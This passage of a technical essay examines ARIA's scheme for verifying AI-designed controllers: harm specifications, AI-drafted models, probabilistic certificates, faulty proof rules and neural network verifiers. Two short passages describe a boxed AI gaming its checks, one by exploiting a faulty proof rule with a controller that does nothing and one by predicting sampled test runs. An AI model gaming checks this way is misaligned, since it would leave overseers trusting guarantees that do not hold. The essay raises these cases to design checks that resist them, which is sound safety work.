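- Harmed(v, …) is true if person v comes to harm in that course of events. Modellers have to define it in terms of the model's states.

The specification limits the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Harm from a storm doesn't count towards this limit if the storm would have hurt the same people anyway.

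The formula treats harm to one person the same as harm to a whole city, because it depends only on whether there is at least one victim. The period the limit covers depends on the definition of "harmed". If the limit applies to each day separately, a controller could reach it every day, for a total risk of about 3.6% over a year.

Comparing outcomes under the same luck requires more of the model than an ordinary forecast does. Suppose 10% of patients come to harm with the controller, and 10% would come to harm without it. The controller has harmed nobody in this sense if they are the same patients, but it has harmed 10% if they are all different patients. No clinical trial can tell these cases apart, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. The modellers have to know enough about causes to say what would have happened to a particular patient, or else assume the worst case,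 10%, which is a thousand times the limit.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a reason to accept this burden. It proposes a formal definition of harm based on causal models and shows that any definition using only what actually happened must conflict with basic intuitions in some cases. For example, if a hospital admits dying patients, many of them will die, and we can't tell from the outcomes alone whether the treatment hurt or helped them.

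But doing nothing is a poor baseline when inaction is dangerous. For example, if only 1 in 20,000 patients on a ventilator would survive without it, the "not harmed" half of the condition is true for at most 1 in 20,000 patients. The probability in the formula therefore can't exceed 0.00005, and any ventilator controller passes, including one that kills every patient.

A power grid has the same problem. In the simulator that Zetto and colleagues used, an unattended grid survives on average just under three days of a four-week scenario (10.5%). If a controller caused a blackout in the second week, most of the people affected would have lost power anyway, so the blackout would often not count as harm under the specification. Engineers would also have to decide what "nothing" means on a grid, since leaving every switch where it is is quite different from shutting down the control system.

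The obvious fix, comparing the new controller with the one already in use, can be too strict. Suppose the old ventilator controller harms 1 patient in 1,000 and the new one harms 1 in 2,000, all of whom would have been fine with the old one. The probability that the new controller harms a patient the old one would not have harmed is then 0.0005, five times the limit, so the specification rejects a controller that halves the harm. Requiring only that the new controller's overall rate of harm be lower would avoid this and need no counterfactuals, but it would allow a controller to protect most patients by putting a few at greater risk.

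In a revised version of its first thesis, ARIA also pointed to a decision theory based on regret, which measures how much worse an action turns out than the best action available. Failing to ventilate a patient would then count as a serious fault. Regret looks like a better starting point for ventilators, but someone has to assign values to the outcomes. The 2026 thesis still uses the comparison with doing nothing as its example.

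The original formula can also be too strict for large systems. Almost any action changes small things, such as when people leave home, and over months this changes who is in a road accident. Among millions of people, at least one will be hurt who would otherwise have been fine. If the model included all of this, only a controller that did nothing would pass. In practice the model would leave out road accidents, so what counts as "harm" depends on what the modellers include.

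### Local definitions of harm

Sceptics object that nobody can formalise harm in general, and Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree that it is hard. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. People also disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a capable system optimises against it, after which complaints can fall without harm falling.

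They reply that narrow applications need only local definitions. A specification for medical research could limit how dangerous the proposed molecules may be. One for a self-driving car could consist of traffic rules and a ban on collisions. It can describe the behaviour of the whole car even though nobody can formally define what it means for the camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly. For a ventilator, doctors might require that, with probability at least 0.9999 over 24 hours, the airway pressure never exceeds a set limit and the patient's blood oxygen never stays below a set level for more than three minutes. This specification avoids the problem of comparing with inaction, because a ventilator that does nothing would quickly violate it.

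The reply works well for equipment with a few measurable limits, which is where ARIA planned to begin. It works less well for broader tasks. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which brings back the general notion of harm that local definitions were supposed to avoid. Even a narrow definition can leave out something important. A ventilator could keep pressure and oxygen within their limits while slowly weakening the patient's breathing muscles, and the specification above would not prevent it.

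The scheme needs people who know each application well enough to list the ways it can go wrong, but it doesn't need a complete theory of harm. Writing such a list, and a model detailed enough to support it, is slow work. ARIA hoped AI would help most with this step.

### Models drafted by AI

ARIA wanted to train the experts' AI assistants to extract equations from scientific papers, physical measurements from spreadsheets, charts and engineering drawings, and patterns from recordings of a system in operation. The assistants would also suggest corrections to inconsistent data and discuss each part of the model with the experts, much as programmers review one another's code. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related method in which language models write probabilistic programs, which include random choices and so can serve as environment models.

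Suppose an assistant drafting the model of the failing component finds 12 failures in 6,000 steps of maintenance records. It proposes p = 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.0035. An expert then has to find out how those failures were recorded, because the checker can't detect errors in the records. If technicians logged some failures as planned maintenance, the true rate is higher and the interval may be wrong.

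ARIA says that, across the programme, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, so people need to examine them with particular care. It is funding tools that would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These could help a lot, because a simulated run in which the ventilator does something absurd is much easier to judge than a page of equations. But an audit is useful only if reviewers would notice a mistake, and they may stop looking for mistakes when a long, fluent draft is mostly right.

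Experiments in 2026 suggest that there would be many mistakes to find. The best evidence concerns TLA+, a language engineers use to describe distributed computer systems. A TLA+ specification defines the possible starting states and the steps that may follow each state, so although it is called a specification, it resembles an environment model with set-valued uncertainty and no probabilities.

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models write TLA+ specifications from descriptions in ordinary English. Earlier tests graded specifications on whether they were grammatical or resembled a reference answer. *TLA+-Bench* uses a model checker, a program that explores every state the described system can reach and decides whether the required properties hold. The benchmark contains 403 specifications that passed the model checker and 897 known only to be grammatical.

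The strongest model was correct 16% of the time. This rose to 26% when the researchers also supplied the interface names, so some of the failures were probably due to mismatched names rather than misunderstanding. Open-weight models were correct at most 1% of the time. All the models wrote grammatical TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+, and their accuracy fell sharply on harder problems. This is awkward for an auditor, because a draft that looks professional and runs without errors is still more likely to be wrong than right.

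The result is less discouraging for ARIA's plan for two reasons. Experts would work with the assistant over many rounds, whereas the headline figure measures unaided drafts, and a model checker can reject bad drafts automatically. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance of being correct, ten attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one correct draft. But attempts are not independent, because a language model that misreads a description once tends to misread it again. The benchmark also supplies the properties that a correct answer must satisfy. For a new grid model, somebody has to write those properties first, and if the same assistant writes them, it may repeat its misunderstanding.

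*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) describes another large test, which covered 30 language models from eight families and 205 specifications, used four ways of prompting, and checked both grammar and meaning. The paper suggests that language models have difficulty with TLA+ because only a few hundred modules are public, compared with millions of samples in languages such as Python and C. ARIA's common modelling language would start with no public examples. The original plan was to train assistants specially to write it. That would require many correct models written in the language, and experts would have to write or audit most of the first ones.

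## Certificates that bound the probability of failure

Once experts have settled on a model and a specification, a proof has to cover every path the system might take, and there are usually infinitely many. A certificate makes it unnecessary to follow each path. It is a function that assigns a number to each state, and the proof shows how this number can change in a single step. A theorem then turns that fact about single steps into a statement about whole paths. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls the conditions that the function must meet a "proof rule" and a function that meets them a "certificate". In ARIA's scheme, the checker would test each certificate against a proof rule that people had chosen beforehand.

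### Systems without randomness

Suppose the heated room has no draughts, so that its closed loop is x' = 0.5x. If the temperature is within 1 degree of the target now, it will be within half a degree at the next step, and by the same argument it will stay within 1 degree for ever. A set of states that the closed loop can't leave is called an invariant set. If an invariant set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is safe for all time. The proof still works with small disturbances. If no draught exceeds 0.5 degrees, |x'| is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

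A Lyapunov function gives a family of invariant sets. Like stored energy, it is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step until the target is reached. For the room, V = x² works, because one step reduces it to 0.25x². Since V can't rise, the set where V is at most c is invariant for any number c, and since V keeps shrinking towards zero, the room approaches its target. Computer scientists use a similar device, the ranking function, to prove that programs stop. If a program removes one item from a list on each pass, the number of items left is a ranking function. It is a whole number that falls on every pass and can't go below zero, so the program must stop.

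A barrier function proves safety without proving that the system settles anywhere. It is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step can take it from zero or below to a positive value. A frictionless pendulum swings forever, so no Lyapunov function can show that it comes to rest. But its energy is constant, so "energy minus the starting energy" is a barrier function proving that it never swings higher than it began. Researchers introduced barrier certificates for hybrid systems in 2004, according to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

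### When the number falls only on average

If the draughts follow a normal distribution, any size of draught is possible, so no bounded range of temperatures is invariant. The room will eventually leave any such range with probability 1, though this may take longer than the age of the universe. A useful guarantee therefore needs either a deadline or a goal that completes the system's task.

The main tool is the supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value at the next step is never higher than its current value. One example is the wealth of a gambler who plays only games that are fair or favour the house. She starts with £1, can't borrow, and stops if she ever has £100. Her average wealth can't exceed £1 at any time. If she reaches £100 with probability p, those outcomes contribute 100p to the average, and the others contribute at least zero because she can't borrow. So 100p is at most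 1, and her chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100, however she plays. The French mathematician Jean Ville published this kind of inequality in 1939, and the first barrier certificates for random systems relied on it.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, applied the idea to controllers that must reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state. They call the certificate a reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a function V of the state that satisfies four conditions:

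1. V is at least 0 at every state the system can land in.
2. V is at most 1 at every starting state.
3. V is at least β at every unsafe state, where β is a number greater than 1.
4. At every state outside the goal where V is at most β, the expected value of V after one step is lower than its current value by at least ε, where ε is a fixed positive number.

The theorem also requires that the goal and the unsafe states do not overlap and that each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones and follows the distribution in the model. Žikelić and colleagues further assume that the state space is bounded and that a small change in the state has only a proportionally small effect on the next state. Condition 4 has to hold at every point of a continuous space, which is hard to check when the controller is a neural network.

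To prove the bound, we follow the system from its start and freeze it as soon as it reaches the goal or V reaches β. The expected value of V begins at no more than 1 and never rises. Let p be the probability that the system has frozen with V at β or above by a given step. As with the gambler, βp is at most 1, so p is at most 1/β. This holds for every step, however late, and the system can't enter an unsafe state without V reaching β. So the chance of reaching an unsafe state before the goal is at most 1/β.

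Condition 4 also ensures that the system eventually freezes with probability 1. Each step before freezing lowers the expected value of V by at least ε, and V can't go below zero, so the average number of such steps is finite, at most 1/ε. The system therefore reaches the goal first with probability at least 1 - 1/β. A specification that requires success 99.99% of the time needs β = 10,000.

For example, suppose the room starts up to 2 degrees off target, the goal is to get within half a degree, and a deviation of 6 degrees would damage equipment. If x is the deviation in degrees, the function V = x²/4 is at most 1 at the start and at least 9 at the unsafe states. After one step, its expected value is (0.25x² + 0.01)/4. Outside the goal, this is at least 0.044 lower than the current value, so the chance of damage before the room reaches its goal is at most 1/9, and the average time until the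 room reaches either the goal or an unsafe state is at most 23 steps. Both bounds are valid but very pessimistic, since the room would normally reach its goal in two or three steps.

### A deadline instead of a goal

A room controller has no point at which its task is finished. The operators want to know the chance of failure within some number of steps T. For this the certificate may be allowed to rise a little. Suppose that V is never negative, that it is at least γ at every unsafe state (γ is a level here, not the discount factor of reinforcement learning), and that at every state where V is below γ it is expected to rise by at most c in one step. Then

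P(V reaches γ within T steps) ≤ (V(start) + cT) / γ.

The proof again freezes the system, this time only when V reaches γ. Each step adds at most c to the expected value of V, so after T steps it is at most V(start) + cT. If p is the probability that the system has frozen by then, the expected value is also at least γp, so p is at most (V(start) + cT)/γ. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) states the same result with γ set to 1 and notes that it applies only when the unsafe set does not move.

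Suppose the room with draughts, x' = 0.5x + w, starts exactly on target, and failure means a deviation of 1 degree or more at any of the next 100 steps. With V = x², the expected value after a step is 0.25x² + 0.01, so the expected rise in V is 0.01 - 0.75x². This is largest at x = 0, which gives c = 0.01. V starts at 0 and is at least 1 at failure, so the bound is (0 + 0.01 × 100)/1 = 1, which is useless because every probability is at most 1.

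Next let V = exp(25x²), and assume that the draughts follow a normal distribution. For a normal variable X with mean m and variance s²,

E[exp(λX²)] = exp(λm² / (1 - 2λs²)) / √(1 - 2λs²),

provided that 2λs² is less than 1. Here λ = 25, m = 0.5x and s² = 0.01, so the expected value after one step is √2 · exp(12.5x²), which is √2 · √V. The expected rise is therefore √2 · √V - V. V is never below 1, and over that range the rise is largest at V = 1, where it equals √2 - 1, or about 0.414. V starts at 1 and is e²⁵, about 72 billion, at failure. The bound is (1 + 41.4) divided by 72 billion, or about 6 in 10 billion.

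Both calculations use the same controller and the same model, so the difference between their results comes entirely from the certificate. The remaining rows below come from the same method with two other functions.

| Certificate V | Largest expected rise c | V at failure | Bound for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 0.00036 | 1 | 0.036 |
| exp(25x²) | 0.414 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
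| exp(35x²) | 2.48 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |

The formula adds the largest possible rise at every step, as if the room were always in its worst state. A steep function makes this amount tiny compared with the value at failure, but the function can be too steep. With exp(37.5x²), the expected value after a step is twice the current value at every state, and the bound becomes useless again.

All of these bounds are far above the actual probability of failure. The room's temperature settles at a standard deviation of about 0.115 degrees, which puts failure nearly nine standard deviations away, and the actual chance of failure within 100 steps is below 1 in 10¹⁵. The best certificate in the table overstates it by a factor of more than 300. That wouldn't matter to an operator whose specification allows 1 failure in 10,000, but with x² or x⁴ as the certificate, the checker would have to reject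 this controller even though it meets the specification. This is a small example of premise 3, that a safe controller needs a certificate that somebody can find.

The better certificates also depend on a stronger assumption. The calculation for x² uses only the mean and standard deviation of the draughts, whereas the one for exp(25x²) needs the whole normal distribution. Suppose instead that there is usually no draught, but each step has a 1% chance of a gust that moves the temperature by exactly 1 degree, up or down with equal chance. The mean is still 0 and the standard deviation is still 0.1. But the first gust causes a failure, and the chance of at least one gust in 100 steps is 1 - 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%. If the engineers know only the mean and standard deviation, no valid certificate can give a bound below 63%. The bound of 6 in 10 billion is guaranteed only if they are right about the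 shape of the distribution and the draughts are no larger than the model allows.

### Better proof rules

Mathematicians can improve the bound by changing the proof rule as well as the function. Cao and colleagues compared several rules for problems in which a controller must reach a goal safely.

An older rule uses one function, a supermartingale, to limit the chance of ever leaving the safe set, and another to guarantee progress towards the goal. But normally distributed wind, for example, will eventually blow a delivery drone out of any bounded area, so the first function can't certify anything, even if the drone always delivers its parcel long before then. The reach-avoid supermartingale avoids this problem because it doesn't cover what happens after the system reaches the goal. However, V must be defined wherever the system might land, so the original theorem assumes a region that the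 system can never leave. Many systems have no such region. Cao and colleagues note that the theorem fails for these systems without a further condition, such as V being at least β everywhere outside the region.

Another rule works directly with the probability of success. It asks for a bounded function h that is at most 1 in the goal and at most 0 outside the safe set. Everywhere else,

h(x) ≤ λ E[h(x')],

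where λ is a fixed number slightly below 1. The success probability from any starting state is then at least h. To see why, apply the inequality over and over. After t steps, h(start) is at most the probability of having reached the goal, plus a remainder from runs still under way. The remainder is at most λᵗ times the largest value of h, so it shrinks to nothing.

The comparison covered four systems with two state variables each. This last rule and a related one that uses two functions could solve all four, while the older two-function rule often failed. On one system, the team represented the certificates as neural networks with two layers of four units and asked for a success probability of 0.8. The search for a reach-avoid supermartingale failed, but the search for h succeeded in 22 seconds. With eight units per layer, both succeeded. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control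 Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) contains a variant in which V must fall by a fixed fraction at each step instead of a fixed amount. Cao and colleagues report that any function valid under one version is valid under the other with different constants. In this experiment, though, the search for the fractional version took about half as long.

When the model and the certificate are both polynomials, the search for a certificate can use sums of squares. The polynomial x² - 2x + 2 equals (x - 1)² + 1², so it is never negative. Standard optimisation software can look for such decompositions, and a checker can confirm one by multiplying it out, though rounding needs some care. Cao and colleagues found polynomial certificates in seconds for two systems on which their neural search failed. Their fourth system includes a sine, so this method doesn't apply to it.

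### Certificates that change with time

A certificate can also take account of how much time is left. For the room, let t be the number of steps taken so far, and let

V(x, t) = 1 - 0.99^(100 - t) · (1 - x²).

This function is never negative during the 100 steps, is at least 1 at failure, and its expected value does not rise at any step. The probability of failure is therefore at most the function's starting value, 1 - 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. x² gave a bound of 1 using the same information about the draughts, their standard deviation. No tighter bound than 63% can be proved from the standard deviation alone, because the probability of failure with the rare gusts equals this bound.

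Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, automated the approach by searching for a separate polynomial for each step. One of their test systems is a simplified aircraft with three state variables, which reached its goal safely in 99% of simulations. A single polynomial of degree 20 for the whole flight certified a success probability of 0. With a polynomial of degree 6 for each step, they certified 0.55 for a horizon of 10 steps in about a minute, and 0.99 for 30 steps in about 19 minutes. (The longer horizon gives the aircraft more time to reach its goal.)

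In the worst case, computing time grows with the cube of the number of steps. It also grows steeply with the number of state variables, so polynomials of this kind won't be enough for a national grid. For a model of three heated rooms, certifying a success probability of 0.74 over 10 steps took about 100 minutes, and the probability in simulation was 0.82.

### Whether a certificate exists

Most proof rules are sound but not complete. If the search finds a certificate, the system meets its specification, but if it finds none, the system may be unsafe, the rule may be too weak, or the search may have stopped too early. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves, under suitable assumptions, that a certificate exists if a system meets a reach-avoid specification from every starting state in a closed and bounded set. In those cases, a weak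 rule cannot be the reason that a search finds no certificate.

Such a function might have sudden jumps, which would make it hard for software to represent. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) shows that a polynomial is enough when the true success probability is strictly above the required one at every starting state. The main extra assumption is that the noise spreads out the next state, so the system is very unlikely to land in any very small region. For polynomial systems, a search through sums of squares of increasing degree will then eventually find a certificate.

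This is encouraging for premise 3, but the search may take a long time. The theorem puts no practical limit on the degree, and the number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree. If the controller is unsafe, the search continues without an answer. Operators would have to decide when to stop, and they would sometimes give up on a safe controller.

### Theorems that turned out to be false

All of this assumes that the proof rule is correct. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) offered a guarantee of safety with probability 1 for systems in continuous time. One version uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The controller must keep the average rate of change of h at or above -h. This works without randomness, because h can shrink towards zero but never reach it. The paper claimed that it also works with random disturbances.

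*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the claim with a counterexample. Let x follow Brownian motion with no control, call x ≥ 0 safe, and let h = x. The average rate of change of h is 0, which is never below -h inside the safe set, so the condition holds. But if x starts at 1, the probability that it goes below zero by time 100 is about 92%, whereas the theorem gives 0%.

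The mistake was in the original proof's induction, which divided time into intervals at the moments when h crosses a certain level and showed that the desired inequality carried over from each interval to the next. This proves the inequality for all time only if the intervals eventually extend past every moment. But after Brownian motion crosses a level, it crosses it again infinitely often within any length of time, however short. Infinitely many intervals therefore accumulate at a single moment, and the induction never reaches later times. So and colleagues cite five later papers that used the false guarantee.

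They found a different proof that holds for another version, whose function grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. This version requires the push away from the edge to increase without limit, and fast enough, as the system approaches the edge. A real heater or motor has a maximum power, so it can't supply such a push. With steady random noise of this kind, engineers should therefore expect a failure probability above zero and try to bound it.

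The paper by Mazouz and colleagues has a smaller gap, in a rule that uses a single function R. Apart from some permitted slack, R must be at most 1 in the goal, at most 0 at unsafe states and at least some number p at the start, and its expected value must never fall while the system is safe and outside the goal. As printed, the rule is meant to guarantee success with probability at least p, but a system that starts outside the goal and never moves is a counterexample. Suppose R is 1 at the start and declines smoothly to 0 at the edge of the safe set. Because the system never moves, its value of R never changes, so every condition holds with p = 1, yet the system never reaches its goal. Cao and colleagues include the missing assumption in a closely related rule for an unlimited horizon: the system must have no chance of staying for ever in the safe region outside the goal. The bounds from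 the time-varying certificates of Mazouz and colleagues still hold, because that theorem has a condition that excludes the motionless system.

A boxed AI rewarded for accepted certificates could exploit this gap even if the checker had no bugs, because doing nothing is easy to certify under the faulty rule. The proof rules therefore need formal proofs that a computer has verified down to the axioms of probability. This is manageable, since a few rules would serve for a great many controllers.

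### Proofs, samples and estimates

A certificate for the room proves that, if the model is right, the chance of failure within 100 steps is at most 6 in 10 billion.

Sampled runs can show only that the failure rate is below some figure at a stated confidence, because the sample might have been lucky. By the calculation used earlier for the power grid, matching the certificate's figure at 95% confidence would take about 5 billion runs without a failure. Researchers often call such claims PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, where "approximately" refers to the tolerated failure rate and "probably" to the confidence. But sampling does not require a complete model. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) addresses the case in which nobody knows how the disturbances are distributed, which rules out the calculation with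 exp(25x²).

Statistical bounds can be nearly as good as proofs when the required probability is modest. In one of Mazouz and colleagues' examples, 1,000 simulations gave a success rate of 0.96, which supports a claim of about 0.95 at 95% confidence. Their certificates also reached 0.95, though they cover every starting state in the set, not just those sampled. Žikelić and colleagues object that when a method checks each action statistically, the errors can add up over long periods. If every action has up to a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the guarantee is worthless after 1,000 actions.

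Samples also need protection from the boxed system. If it could choose the sampled runs, or predict the random numbers used to generate them, it could design a controller that passes exactly those runs. The operators would have to draw the samples themselves after the controller was final.

An estimate that becomes correct only as computation grows supports neither of these claims. Amortised inference is a common example. Exact Bayesian reasoning about a complicated model can take an enormous calculation for each new question, so developers instead generate many artificial cases from the model and train a neural network to map observations directly to answers. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and each later answer takes little. For the component with a failure probability of either 0.001 or 0.003 per step, such a network might learn that after 1,000 steps without a failure,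 the chance of a failure in the next 100 is about 0.11. With unlimited training and a large enough network, its answers would approach the exact ones. But after any finite amount of training, it may be badly wrong about a history unlike those it trained on, and users could not detect the error from its output.

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a more cautious use of Bayesian reasoning in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their system would weigh many candidate models of the world by the evidence. Before an action, it would look for the model that predicts the most harm among those still plausible, and would block the action if the predicted harm was too high.

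This can work because, by the casino argument, the true model's weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 5% of its starting value. The argument applies because the reciprocal of that weight is a supermartingale under the true model. Suppose the two models of the component start with equal weight, and the system discards a model once its weight drops below 0.025. While both remain, the cautious bound on failure over the next 100 steps is 0.26. After about 1,830 steps without a failure, the system discards the model with p = 0.003, and the bound falls to 0.095. If the true model is one of the two, the system has at most a 5% chance of ever discarding it.

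With two models, the calculation is exact and gives a bound with a stated chance of error. A realistic collection would contain far too many models to weigh individually, so a neural network would have to estimate the weights and search for the most harmful plausible model. If it missed that model, the reported risk would be too low. More computation should make such misses rarer, but the operators could never say at a given moment that the risk is at most the reported figure, only that the figure is their best estimate. A checker given only that figure could not verify it.

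## Why neural networks are hard to verify

Checking the conditions on the room's certificate took only a few lines of algebra. If the controller is a neural network with thousands of weights, and the certificate is perhaps another network, the algebra is far too long to do by hand, so software called a neural network verifier has to do it.

A verifier receives a network, a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the task as showing that

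Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X,

where Φ is the network, X the region and S the unsafe set. The verifier can answer "verified", produce a counterexample, or answer "unknown". Like a proof rule, it can be sound without being complete. A complete verifier, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines it, verifies every property that is true.

Certificate conditions fit this form because engineers can join the controller, the equations of the environment model and the certificate into one larger network. This network takes a state as input and outputs how much the certificate's value falls in one step. Any output smaller than the required fall is unsafe.

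### Bounds, splits and solvers

Most verifiers are built for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum it receives. We call it active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. Here is a network with one input and two units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x).

Suppose x lies between -1 and 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each unit in turn. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum, f(x), between 0 and 2. But f(x) is the absolute value of x, so its true range is 0 to 1. The interval calculation ignores that both units depend on the same x and that only one of them can therefore be above zero at a time. If the specification required an output of at most 1.5, a verifier using this method would return "unknown" even though the network is safe.

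Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. For x between -1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. For x between 0 and 1, the two units are exchanged and the sum has the same bounds, so the two halves together give the true range.

The number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, though. Suppose a network adds up the absolute values of k inputs, each between -1 and 1. The true maximum is k. The input region has 2^k corners, where every input is either -1 or 1. If a box contains two corners, at least one input covers the whole range from -1 to 1. Interval bounds give an upper bound of 2 for that input's absolute value and at least 1 for each of the others, so the total is more than k. Proving that the maximum is k therefore requires a separate box for each corner, which means over a million boxes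 for 20 inputs.

Better bounds can make these splits unnecessary. A linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 - x)/2. They add up to exactly 1, because the two occurrences of x cancel. The same calculation proves the bound of k for k inputs without a single split. The lower bound depends on the slopes. If both are 0.5, the lower lines cancel as well and give 0, the true minimum. Slopes of 1 and 0 give only f(x) ≥ x, which can be as low as -1. A widely used verifier called α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes to get the best bound it can.

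Linear relaxation also has its limits. The network

g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) - 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1)

draws a triangle. It rises from 0 at x = -1 to 1 at x = 0 and returns to 0 at x = 1. For x between -2 and 2, interval bounds give a maximum of 4, and the best linear relaxation of this kind gives 2. After a split at 0, the relaxation gives 1 on each side, which is exact.

Verifiers automate this combination with the branch and bound algorithm, which *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes. The verifier keeps a list of unsolved problems, starting with the original one. It takes a problem from the list and computes a bound. If the bound proves the property, the verifier removes the problem. Otherwise, it splits the problem and adds the parts to the list. It can split either the range of an input or a ReLU unit, where one part covers the case in which the unit is active and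 the other the case in which it is inactive. Input splitting works well for controllers with a few sensor readings, but it is impractical for images because they have too many pixels. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the smaller input regions at once.

The last family of methods hands the whole question to a general-purpose solver. One common translation, a mixed-integer linear program, introduces for each unit a switch b that is either 0 or 1, and requires

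z = y - s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 - b), s ≤ Mb,

where y is the unit's output, s is a helper variable and M is a number at least as large as z can get in either direction. If b = 0, then s must be 0 and y = z, so the unit is active. If b = 1, then y = 0. Once every switch has a value, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which software solves quickly. For f there are four settings. With one unit active and the other inactive, the output is at most 1, and the other two settings are possible only at x = 0. A solver can also learn from such dead ends. After finding that both units of f can be active only at x = 0, it can record the fact and skip that combination later.

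### What NP-completeness implies

If a verifier can't tell whether each of 30 units in a network is on or off, it may have to check 2^30 combinations, about a billion. Good bounds and facts learned during the search let it skip most of them in many networks, but probably no method can do this for every network. The problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that any algorithm for such a problem has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

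Katz and colleagues claimed this result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. One half of the result is that an unsafe network always has evidence of being unsafe that is easy to check. The original argument was to guess an unsafe input and run the network on it, but nobody had shown that such an input could always be written down with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active, then use a linear program to check whether any unsafe input activates exactly those units.

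The other half shows that verification is at least as hard as a well-known puzzle in logic, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three conditions of which at least one must hold, and the question is whether all the clauses can hold together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 - ReLU(1 - x₁ - x₂ - x₃)

is 1 if at least one of the three variables is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results, with a few more units to rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. For a formula with 50 clauses, the output can reach 50 only if the formula has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula fast. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays this hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

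A ReLU network is easier to verify when it has few inputs, but it can still be hard. The network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units, the number of regions grows at most like n^(hd). It also proves that, if a standard conjecture about 3-SAT holds, checking the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

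None of this shows how long a typical network takes to verify. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions, has been a standard test since 2017. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units, so the formula above allows roughly 50^30, or 10^51, regions. The first verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 test questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Even networks made from 3-SAT formulas can be manageable. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems in one test set of such networks, made from formulas with up to 100 variables.

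In ARIA's scheme the worst case matters even less, because the boxed AI can choose which network to submit and train it to be easy to verify. But the AI still has to find a network that also controls its environment well.

### Checking a certificate on a grid

A more direct way to check a certificate is to divide the state space into cells, test the condition at the centre of each cell, and use a bound on how fast the function changes to check the rest of the cell. This bound is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving a distance r changes the function's value by at most Lr.

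The certificate V = x²/4 for the room must be expected to fall whenever the deviation is between 0.5 and 6 degrees. The expected fall in one step is

D(x) = 0.1875x² - 0.0025.

D is steepest at x = 6, where it changes by 2.25 per degree. If we use this slope everywhere, a cell of width h passes when D at its centre is greater than 2.25 × h/2. The cell next to the goal is the hardest to prove, because D is only about 0.04 there. Proving the condition for positive deviations takes 128 equal cells.

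An adaptive grid uses large cells where the condition holds easily and a separate slope bound for each cell. Here it needs only four cells, in degrees: 0.5 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 to 6. In the second cell, D is 0.419 at the centre and the slope is at most 0.75. No point in the cell is more than half a degree from the centre, so D is at least 0.419 - 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.044 throughout the cell.

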